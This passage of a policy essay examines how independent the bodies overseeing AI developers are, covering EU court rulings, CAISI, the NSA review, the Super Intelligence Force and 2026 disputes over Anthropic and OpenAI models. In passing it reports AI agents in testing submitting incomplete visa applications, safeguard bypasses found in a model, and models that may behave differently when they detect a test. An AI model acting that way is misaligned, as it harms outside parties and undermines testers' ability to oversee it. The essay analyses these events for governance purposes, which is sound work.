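European Union law gives national governments much less choice. A 1995 directive required every member state to have authorities that supervise the use of personal data with "complete independence". Germany's regional governments oversaw the authorities responsible for private companies, and Germany argued that independence from those companies was enough. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that a government might want access to companies' data for tax or police purposes, or might favour a company for economic reasons. The Court held that the risk of political influence alone was enough to compromise an authority's independence, since the authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its overseers. *Cook* applies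 similar reasoning to a governor who knows that any misstep could become a pretext for dismissal.

Germany also made an argument much like Roberts's, that democracy requires officials to answer to a government that answers to parliament. The Court of Justice replied that some public bodies may be outside this hierarchy if they remain accountable in other ways. Parliament or the government can appoint their heads, parliament can define their powers and demand reports, and courts can review their decisions. The two courts thus disagree about whether accountability requires the power to dismiss officials. They were also interpreting different texts, since the European law expressly required independence.

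Later cases extended the requirement to staff and terms of office. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court held that Austria's data protection authority was not sufficiently independent, even though its members took no instructions, because its office was part of the Federal Chancellery and a civil servant under government supervision ran its daily business. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), it held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced his office with a new authority. Otherwise, a government could remove any regulator by reorganising the agency. The judgment came only about five months before the commissioner's term would have ended. Cook, by contrast, kept her post during the litigation because an American court had issued an injunction.

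Energy regulators have similar protection from instructions. German law let the federal government decide how the regulator calculated charges for using electricity and gas networks. In another *Commission v Germany* case (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that EU directives reserve this task for the regulator. Governments may still issue general energy policy guidelines, as long as these do not concern the regulator's own tasks. In a Slovak case in 2020, the Court also allowed the government to appoint and dismiss the energy regulator's chair, provided that the regulator could still decide independently.

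| | US Federal Trade Commission | US Federal Reserve Board | EU national data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | At will | For cause, after a chance to reply | Only for serious misconduct or loss of eligibility |
| Government instructions | White House reviews major rules | None on monetary policy | Forbidden |
| Budget | Congress decides | Board decides | Separate public budget |
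| Who could weaken or restore protection from dismissal? | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment | Congress | EU lawmakers, within limits set by the EU treaties |

### Ceilings and floors

The models assume that a government can choose any degree of independence. In practice, American constitutional law limits how independent most federal regulators can be, while EU law requires a minimum degree of independence for some national regulators. *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, so it does not stop American states from protecting their own regulators. How much an upper limit matters depends on how the benefits of independence grow as independence increases.

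In the worked example, an incumbent with an even chance of re-election gained the most, 1.25, when the degree of independence was 0.5. If the law capped independence at 0.3, the incumbent would still gain 1.05, more than four-fifths as much. But in the utility model of Levine and colleagues, the company invests only if the regulator values its profit highly enough. If the law capped independence just below the level needed for that, the whole benefit would be lost. The government would then have to reassure investors in some other way, such as a contract that courts will enforce.

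A floor mainly affects governments that would not have chosen independence. In the same example, an incumbent with a 90% chance of re-election has a payoff of 9 without any independence and 6.6 if the law requires a degree of 0.8. It will try to reduce that loss, for instance by appointing an ally or giving the regulator fewer tasks. But the floor also helps such a government make a promise believable, which it could not do alone, because it cannot repeal EU law by itself.

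Neither limit is permanent. In 1935 the Supreme Court wrote that the validity of the FTC's protection "cannot well be doubted", and Congress designed agencies on that basis for 91 years. Landes and Posner allowed for the chance that judges would strike down a law an interest group had paid for. A legislature that insulates a regulator also has to consider that judges may strike down the insulation but leave the regulator's powers in place.

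## How independent are the public bodies that oversee AI developers?

*Trump v. Slaughter* changed little for the American bodies that examine advanced AI models, because none of them had removal protection. A president or commerce secretary set up each one without new legislation and can reorganise it the same way. These bodies deal with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. European and state bodies have a firmer legal basis, but most are also close to the politicians who appoint their heads.

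### The testing centre in the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a chemical weapon. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the developers CAISI works with. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. It depends on agreements with developers and cannot demand a model or stop a release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

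CAISI lost two directors within about three months in 2026. Collin Burns was forced out after the White House learned that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over in April and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official indicated Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start, so his departure is weak evidence of political pressure. Burns's removal is stronger evidence. Having a director test a former employer's models is a reasonable concern, but Burns could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic, as Doug Gurr reportedly did with Amazon at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

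By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration had started calling AI "super intelligence". According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report based on unnamed officials, the White House was also planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

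Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants a law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but on its own it would not stop a commerce secretary from replacing the director.

### A voluntary review with an intelligence agency in charge

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gives the main decision about new models to a different body, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) requires officials to create secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

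A developer may show the government a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The NSA's director works under the defence secretary, and the president can dismiss the director at will, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025.

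The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary review will miss models whose developers decline to take part, and that the order provides no new money.

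The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different concern, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. The criteria for becoming a trusted partner are not public either. Secrecy about the tests is plausibly justified, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to justify keeping a hospital or a bank from knowing what it must do to qualify. The paper proposes that NIST publish the partner criteria and that government-funded research centres check the standards, with the final decision staying inside government.

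### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which was still formally independent of the president a year earlier.

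The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to do its work, so its recommendations are due in mid-February 2027. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round a model's safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Scott Kupor, another vice chair, has said that it is also looking for ways to verify developers' safety claims (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

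No published document gives the Force power to order developers to do anything, but its leaders already give them instructions. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk. A developer has good reason to comply, because members of the Force run bodies that can investigate it or cancel its contracts. In December the Force met companies to set dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they had signed with Trump in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

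### London, Brussels and New York

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models much as CAISI does. It is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its staff are civil servants, and developers give it access voluntarily. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused it more on security, without needing Parliament's approval. Four months later the US Commerce Department similarly renamed and redirected CAISI, which had been the US AI Safety Institute.

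The European Union's AI Office can draw on much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, make a developer restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The Office is therefore well insulated from any single government, but it has little protection from the Commission's leaders, who also negotiate trade with the United States and promote European AI companies.

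The AI Act also requires each member state to have authorities that enforce its rules on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias" and have adequate money and staff. This standard is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection authorities, and the Act leaves the rules on appointment and dismissal largely to national law. For most high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, however, a country must use its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. EU law therefore requires the most independence where the government itself is using the AI, but does not apply that standard to the Commission's supervision of the most capable models.

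New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect the reports and can write rules, and the state's attorney general can sue for fines. The office cannot block the release of a model. New York could have protected the office's head from dismissal but has not. California has a similar law, under which developers report incidents to the governor's emergency services office.

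| Body | Who appoints and dismisses its head? | Who pays? | Who can instruct it? | What may it order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department, with White House influence | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary; increasingly the White House | Nothing |
| NSA review under Order 14409 (US) | President; Senate confirms appointment | Existing agency budgets | President and defence secretary | Nothing, but decides which models are covered |
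| Super Intelligence Force (US) | President | No budget announced | President and chief of staff | Nothing |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Its ministry | Its ministry | Ministers | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | EU budget | Commission's leaders | Through the Commission: disclosure, withdrawal of a model, fines |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Depends on national law | National budgets, which must be adequate | They must decide independently | Correction or withdrawal of AI systems, fines |
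| New York's AI office | Governor appoints the department's head; state senate confirms | Charges on developers | Department's head | Reports and compliance with its rules; fines need a lawsuit |

On this evidence, the American federal bodies look too weak to need much insulation from political control. They cannot refuse a developer a licence, so controlling them would seem to give a president little power over developers. Three disputes in 2026 showed how much power the president already had from other sources.

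### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted its Defense Department contract to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, after talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage, and it can stop military contractors from using those products in their work for the department.

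The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and that a company which disagreed with an operation might alter or disable its model while soldiers depended on it. Those are respectable reasons for buying from another supplier, but weaker reasons for a label that threatens the company's business with other customers. Critics saw the label as punishment for the company's negotiating position.

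In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law. The administration was still defending its position in court in the summer, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

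The Defense Department was acting as a customer in this dispute, but it includes the NSA, so an official who works under Hegseth decides whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everyone, and they stayed off for weeks.

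The security concern was serious. An earlier version of Mythos had already shown in April how good such models were becoming at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and another company had now reported a way round Fable's safeguards. If that report was right, foreign intelligence services and criminals could have used the model to attack hospitals or banks. Such harm is hard to undo, which is a reason for a government to act before it has all the evidence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and fierce critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

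The criticism is mainly about how the government decided. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues from a free-market position that nobody outside government knew what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model and given assurances that it was safe. According to Londoño, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of any expert evaluation. Anthropic got Fable back on the market through private negotiations, with tighter safeguards that pass users' requests to a weaker model more often.

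Londoño dislikes licensing, but he thinks this was worse in some respects, because a body like the medicines regulator must base its decisions on specific risks and give companies some way to appeal. This is a strong point, because when the Reagan administration cancelled the airbag rule, the Supreme Court could examine its reasons and find them inadequate. When a developer settles with the government in private, a court has no reasons to examine, and other developers don't learn what the government will accept next time.

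None of this proves the decision was political. The government may have had convincing classified evidence, and the tighter safeguards suggest that at least part of the problem was real. But the dispute with the Pentagon gave officials another possible motive, and they published so little that outsiders cannot tell whether they acted for sound security reasons or to retaliate.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

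OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model widely on 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

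A 12-day delay is worthwhile if officials used the time to find and fix dangerous weaknesses. OpenAI might have agreed to it without pressure, since it had already been discussing its plans with the government. But it had just seen a competitor's models forced off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that this implied threat makes the review voluntary in name only. OpenAI could legally refuse, just as a chair of the Competition and Markets Authority can refuse a minister's request to resign, but both sides knew that the government could take other action against the company.

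The secrecy also makes abuse easier. The administration reportedly completed the framework for the voluntary review in early August but did not publish it. In one of the think tank's examples, a president could let the Republican Party use a new model before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. In another, he could delay one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the concern is that the present arrangements would neither prevent nor reveal such abuse.

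### Proposals for a public agency

Several people have proposed replacing these arrangements with a public body that has powers set out in law. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent oversight body. It would license and audit companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, and have strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. The framework did not settle how to protect the body's leaders from the president, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect them.

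The senators' bill of September 2025, which Congress has not passed, dropped the idea of a separate body. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part. The department knows how to handle secrets and dangerous technology, because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But the president can dismiss the energy secretary at will, so the programme would have little insulation from political pressure.

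Cass Sunstein, a law professor who headed the White House office that reviews regulations under Barack Obama, proposes a new regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission would probably have five members. It could investigate, make rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats, and courts could review most of its actions. Sunstein leaves open whether it should issue licences or be funded by AI companies. He would like it to be independent, but doubts that Congress is still allowed to make it so. He therefore suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause.

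No court would enforce such a promise, though breaking it could embarrass the president. In the earlier example, the president wants a rule at 4 and a commissioner wants it at 8. If dismissing her would mean a loss of 1 for the president, she could hold the rule at 5. If breaking a public promise raised that loss to 4, she could hold it at 6. The gain depends on voters or investors caring about the promise, and Trump dismissed members of several commissions even when the law still forbade it. A promise also binds only the president who makes it, so the next president could dismiss the whole commission without breaking his word. Statutory protection, by contrast, helps most against governments that did not make the appointments, in the European evidence.

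MeriTalk describes a more limited bill, the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to the models before release, and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that might help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

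If the NSA missed the deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This would stop a president from blocking a competitor's model by leaving the review unfinished. It would also let a dangerous model through if the agency had too few people to examine it. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, and that is a fair reason to use the NSA. But the bill would make a voluntary review compulsory and leave it with an official whom the president can dismiss at will.

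By mid-November the bill was before two House committees. Like the senators' bill, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. No bill has been introduced to create Sunstein's commission. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, Democrats won new majorities in the November elections, so they will have more influence in the next Congress. But a law that limited the president's control over the release of AI models would still have to survive his veto.

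## Which of these arguments hold for licensing AI developers?

Licensing means deciding whether a developer may train, release or keep offering a model. No American agency has a general power to do this for AI, so nobody can observe how one insulated from politicians would behave. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, lawyers and policy analysts have published arguments about independence and AI, mostly in general terms. Even a Lawfare article that drew a comparison with the Federal Reserve was about how AI companies should govern themselves. The formal models were developed for central banks, utilities and courts, so the calculations below are inferences from that work.

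### Two opposite temptations

The credibility argument applies only if the government gains by breaking a promise once others have relied on it. A government that licenses AI might want to approve an unsafe model because it is popular or strategically useful. Suppose the government promises to refuse any model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. A developer that believes the promise spends a year on safeguards, while one that expects a waiver spends the year making its model more capable. The government must then either approve a risky model or anger customers by refusing it. Nobody seems to have modelled this for AI, but it has the same structure as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which people build on the plain because they expect the government to build a dam to protect them.

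Progress by a foreign rival strengthens the temptation to lower safety standards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper competitor to the best American models, and AI-related shares fell. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Sacks was not announcing a lower safety standard, but a licensing body would hear the same complaint whenever a foreign competitor caught up.

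A government may also want to punish a developer it dislikes or favour one it likes. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, expects that a few "national champions" could dominate the AI industry, which would give these companies and the government strong motives to trade favours. Presidents do intervene in individual technology companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump and his vice president pressed the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia that month to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and that the directors did so 11 days after he had resigned.

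Independence can help with both the temptation to pass a dangerous model and the temptation to block a company the president dislikes, but not if the government relies on choosing an official with a particular bias. Rogoff's central banker is tougher on inflation than the government, and the ideal utility regulator is more generous to the firm, but no single bias counters both temptations in AI. An official chosen for caution would resist pressure to pass the model but might welcome an excuse to block the company. One friendly to the industry would resist blocking the company but might be too willing to pass the model. The "as if" delegation that Levine and colleagues prefer therefore suits AI better, with the government appointing a competent official who has no particular leaning and a legal duty to apply one published standard to every developer.

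Analysts disagree about how much damage unpredictable control does. The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's two models less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this reversal as part of a volatile pattern. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes two critics of AI regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who expect companies to delay new models if such controls continue without explanation. The threat of new controls remains. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

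Jamison (2026) gives the best counter-argument in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*. He argues that removal protection was only one of the things that made American rules stable. Congress defines each agency's powers, new rules take time to make, and courts review them. Policy also changed substantially between administrations when commissioners still had protection. State commissions, which the ruling does not affect, regulate much of the electricity that data centres need.

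This argument is close to Levy and Spiller's finding that other restraints can replace an independent regulator. It is persuasive for data centres but less so for the models themselves. The June controls came in a letter on a Friday afternoon, without the delay of a rulemaking. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A court that takes a year to decide can still protect a power station built to last thirty years. But if a model leads the market for only six months, an 18-day shutdown takes up a tenth of that time before most courts would reach a judgment.

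### Does fast change call for more independence or less?

The faster AI changes, the sooner a fixed mandate goes out of date. A standard written for chatbots may cover very little of what matters about AI agents that can break into other companies' computers. We can use Rogoff's formula to show how this affects the best degree of independence, if we reinterpret its terms.

For licensing, inflation stands for how far the licensing body relaxes its published safety standard, and output stands for the benefits of releasing models. The extra benefit that tempts the government to relax the standard is k, and σ² measures how much new capabilities, attacks and foreign competition change the right decision. The official puts weight m on the benefits of release, compared with society's weight of 1. Relaxing the standard gains nothing on average, because developers who expect it do less safety work.

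| Case | Best m | Loss if the government decides | Loss with the best official | Loss with an official who ignores the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (k = 1, σ² = 4) | 0.53 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 5.00 |
| Larger surprises (k = 1, σ² = 16) | 0.75 | 10.00 | 9.73 | 17.00 |
| Stronger temptation (k = 2, σ² = 4) | 0.31 | 10.00 | 6.94 | 8.00 |
| Both (k = 2, σ² = 16) | 0.53 | 16.00 | 13.88 | 20.00 |

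When surprises are larger, the best official's priorities are closer to the government's own, and delegating to that official reduces the loss by only 0.27. When the temptation is stronger, the best official is much stricter and reduces the loss by about 3, and even an official who cares only about safety would do better than the government.

With both changes, the best m returns to exactly 0.53, because it depends only on the ratio of σ² to k². So the speed of AI progress alone does not settle the question. The answer depends on whether the temptation to relax the standard has grown faster than the uncertainty about what the standard should be, and nobody has measured either.

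Congress could review the mandate more often, so that fewer surprises build up between reviews. If σ² is 16 over four years and surprises build up steadily, it is 8 over two years. The best m then falls from 0.75 to about 0.64, which favors a stricter official. But lobbyists would also get a chance to reopen the mandate every two years.

The information argument, by contrast, favors delegation. In the electricity example, the government preferred to use its own guess rather than delegate to a regulator who wanted three points too much spare capacity, because delegating would have meant a loss of 9 instead of 4. If σ² were 16, using its own guess would mean a loss of 16, so the government should delegate to the same regulator and accept the loss of 9.

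The two results differ because the government sees the surprise as clearly as the central banker does in Rogoff's model, while only the regulator sees it in the electricity example. In Rogoff's model, all that matters is therefore whose response society prefers. With AI, ministers can read about a rival's new model in the news, but they need expert tests to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. This suggests letting ministers respond to changes that anyone can see, and leaving testers free to respond to what only testing can reveal.

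### What if the companies know more than the regulator?

The case for delegating to an expert assumes that the regulator is one. Suppose a regulator can learn only a share r of what the government does not know. Delegation is then worthwhile when:

b² < r × σ²

If σ² is 16 and the regulator's aims differ by b = 3, r must exceed 56%. An AI regulator could easily fall short of that. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Even skilled testers need access to the models, and *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) points out that companies now grant it one release at a time and at their own discretion. An independent body may therefore be able to evaluate only what companies choose to show it, so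 compulsory access may help a new regulator more than protection from removal would.

Gailmard and Patty's argument for job security is also weaker here. AI companies will pay so much for people who can test models that testers will acquire the skills whether or not their government jobs are secure, though they may not stay in those jobs. But security still affects whether they report bad news. The Korea Times' *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026) warns that under the new rules on civil service posts, a technical expert who finds a favoured company's model unsafe could lose their job for reporting it.

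The same job market makes capture harder to prevent. A later job at an AI company is an unusually efficient way to reward a tester, because it is normally legal and may be worth almost as much to the tester as it costs the company. In the gas example, a regulator who received half the value of any bribe still added £124 to the public's expected gain. If the regulator received 90% of the value, that figure would fall to about £24.

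*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this problem for private oversight bodies. Its possible remedies include making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people with recent industry experience from the board, and capping the proportion of such people on the staff. A public agency could adopt all of these rules, but capping the proportion of such staff would reduce the regulator's knowledge and therefore lower r.

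Political control would not necessarily reduce the industry's influence. The June shutdown followed reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the finding to the Treasury secretary. The finding may have been correct, but Rasser objects that a government without a trusted evaluator has to act on a company's unverified claim, which he considers itself a form of capture. By Evans and colleagues' comparison, insulating the regulator increases the industry's influence only if ministers are harder to win over than the regulator. The chief executives of the largest AI companies can usually get a meeting with ministers.

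### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

The November 2026 elections are a test of the argument about political uncertainty. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027, with a Republican still in the White House. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

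One prediction is that this Congress will want to insulate an AI regulator. In *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, Lewis (2018) argues that members of Congress want more insulation when they disagree with the president, but get it only if they can agree among themselves. He tested this on agencies created between 1946 and 1997. In his estimates, divided government makes insulation more likely when the House majority holds roughly 57% to 63% of seats, and the Democrats will have about 60%.

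Lewis's evidence is too weak for us to rely on that match. For four of his five measures of insulation, he cannot rule out that divided government has no effect. Corrigan and Revesz, in The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies*, say that only one study supports the claim, and that it is flawed. Lewis replies that their sample of 68 agencies leaves out most bodies created by executive action, as well as units inside larger departments. As a result, 53 of the 68 were insulated in some way. The dispute matters for AI because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the kind of body their sample excludes.

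De Figueiredo would predict less insulation. In his model of systems with many veto points, such as the American one, only groups that rarely win elections insulate their policies. A party that has just won by a wide margin can hope to take the presidency in 2028, and if it did, it would want a regulator its own president could direct. The Republicans now have more reason to worry about the future, but insulation would reduce their president's current control.

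The formula from the theory of courts gives another reason to doubt that either party will push hard for an independent regulator. In it, an incumbent with an even chance of keeping office chose an independence of 0.5 when it cared a lot about its policy (V = 10), but only 0.1 when the parties wanted similar things (V = 2). Both parties have supporters of compulsory safety duties for frontier developers. If the parties agree about what a licence should require, neither has much policy to protect, though V may still be large if they disagree about who should enforce it or whether particular companies deserve favours.

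The Democrats cannot override a veto alone, because their majorities are 31 seats short of two-thirds in the House and 11 short in the Senate. *Slaughter* also rules out the most familiar form of insulation. Most of the bills under discussion would give new powers to officials whom the president can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns after certain catastrophes. Crowell & Moring mention one plan for an independent AI safety agency, from Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator. The shortage of such plans seems to count against Lewis's prediction, though it may only show that legislators saw no point in writing protections that courts would strike down.

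Congress can also limit the president by leaving stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. A president cannot dismiss a state regulator, and the Democrats will hold 30 governorships. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a more general version of this arrangement, in which several partly independent centres of control each have their own powers. Keeping stricter state laws would protect against a president who is too lenient, but it would do less for a developer that a president wants to punish, since those laws do not stop a federal order.

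Congress could also write detailed procedures into the law, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described, but a later government could exploit them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models governments that use AI in their own administration and write precise rules for checking its decisions. The rules deter open abuse, but a later government can also learn from them which abuses will pass the checks. In licensing, a president who knows exactly which test results justify a refusal could order unusually thorough tests of one disfavoured company's models. Requiring the same tests for every covered model would make that harder.

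### What can voters judge?

In Maskin and Tirole's model, insulating regulators from politicians works better when voters know little about a question and learn the answer slowly. Whether an AI model could help somebody make a pathogen is such a question, and if refusing a licence prevents an attack, nobody will ever know. But some questions about AI are answered quickly. For example, people often publish ways round an AI model's safeguards within days of its release.

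In the earlier example, an elected official always chose correctly once voters had more than a 50% chance of learning the truth before the election. Suppose voters have a 10% chance of discovering an unsafe release in time. If insulated testers published findings that raised that chance to 60%, the official would have enough reason to decide correctly without being insulated herself. Insulating the testers could therefore reduce the need to insulate the licensing official.

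This depends on voters believing the testers. In a Pew survey cited by The Korea Times, about 67% of Americans had little or no faith in the government to regulate AI well. That could be a reason to insulate the testers more from politicians, or a sign that voters would not believe them even if they were insulated.

Testing cannot determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose delaying a safe model does society 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 99. A regulator should then refuse a licence if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If a dangerous release would do only 19 units of harm, the threshold is 5%. A tester's estimate of 3% would justify refusal in the first case but not in the second, so the decision also depends on how bad society considers each outcome.

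Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, proposes to insulate fact-finding from politics and let elected institutions decide "how safe is safe enough". He has an interest in the answer because he heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, but the distinction is sound. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, makes a similar division when he asks whether AI systems should help to set risk thresholds. He adopts the idea that the legislature should provide a clear guiding principle, which comes from American administrative law, and suggests that an accountable human might still have to approve the result.

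Voters are also well placed to judge who gains and who loses from AI. In November, they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. If a government gives some hospitals or companies early access to a restricted model, the choice among them is partly political, and a tester insulated from politicians has no special authority to make it.

In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. If the tester's evidence is compatible with any risk between 0.5% and 10%, reporting only the middle figure of 3% hides much of what legislators need to know. Reporting the whole range would leave more of the decision to legislators, whom voters can remove.

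### Where AI differs from the industries in the models

AI licensing has no agreed equivalent of an inflation target. Nguyen and colleagues note that models become too capable for the tests used to compare them, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model. A year without a disaster could mean that the licensing body was careful or just lucky. The politicians who appoint the body could not give it a numerical target of the kind Svensson proposed for central bankers, and voters could not easily tell whether its independence was working.

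Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and calling early evaluations provisional. If they are right about the science, it would make sense to give a licensing body narrow powers at first and expand them as its predictions prove accurate.

The government is also a customer of AI developers, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model in ways the company refused to allow. A minister who sets water prices does not usually have a military need for the water company's product. The conflict of interest in AI is closer to the one that worried the European Court of Justice, which feared that governments might want access to the data their own regulators were meant to protect. This conflict strengthens the case for keeping the licensing decision away from departments that buy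 or use the models.

But those departments also have intelligence about who might misuse a model, which a licensing body needs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearance could use it to improve the tests without letting the intelligence agencies write them.

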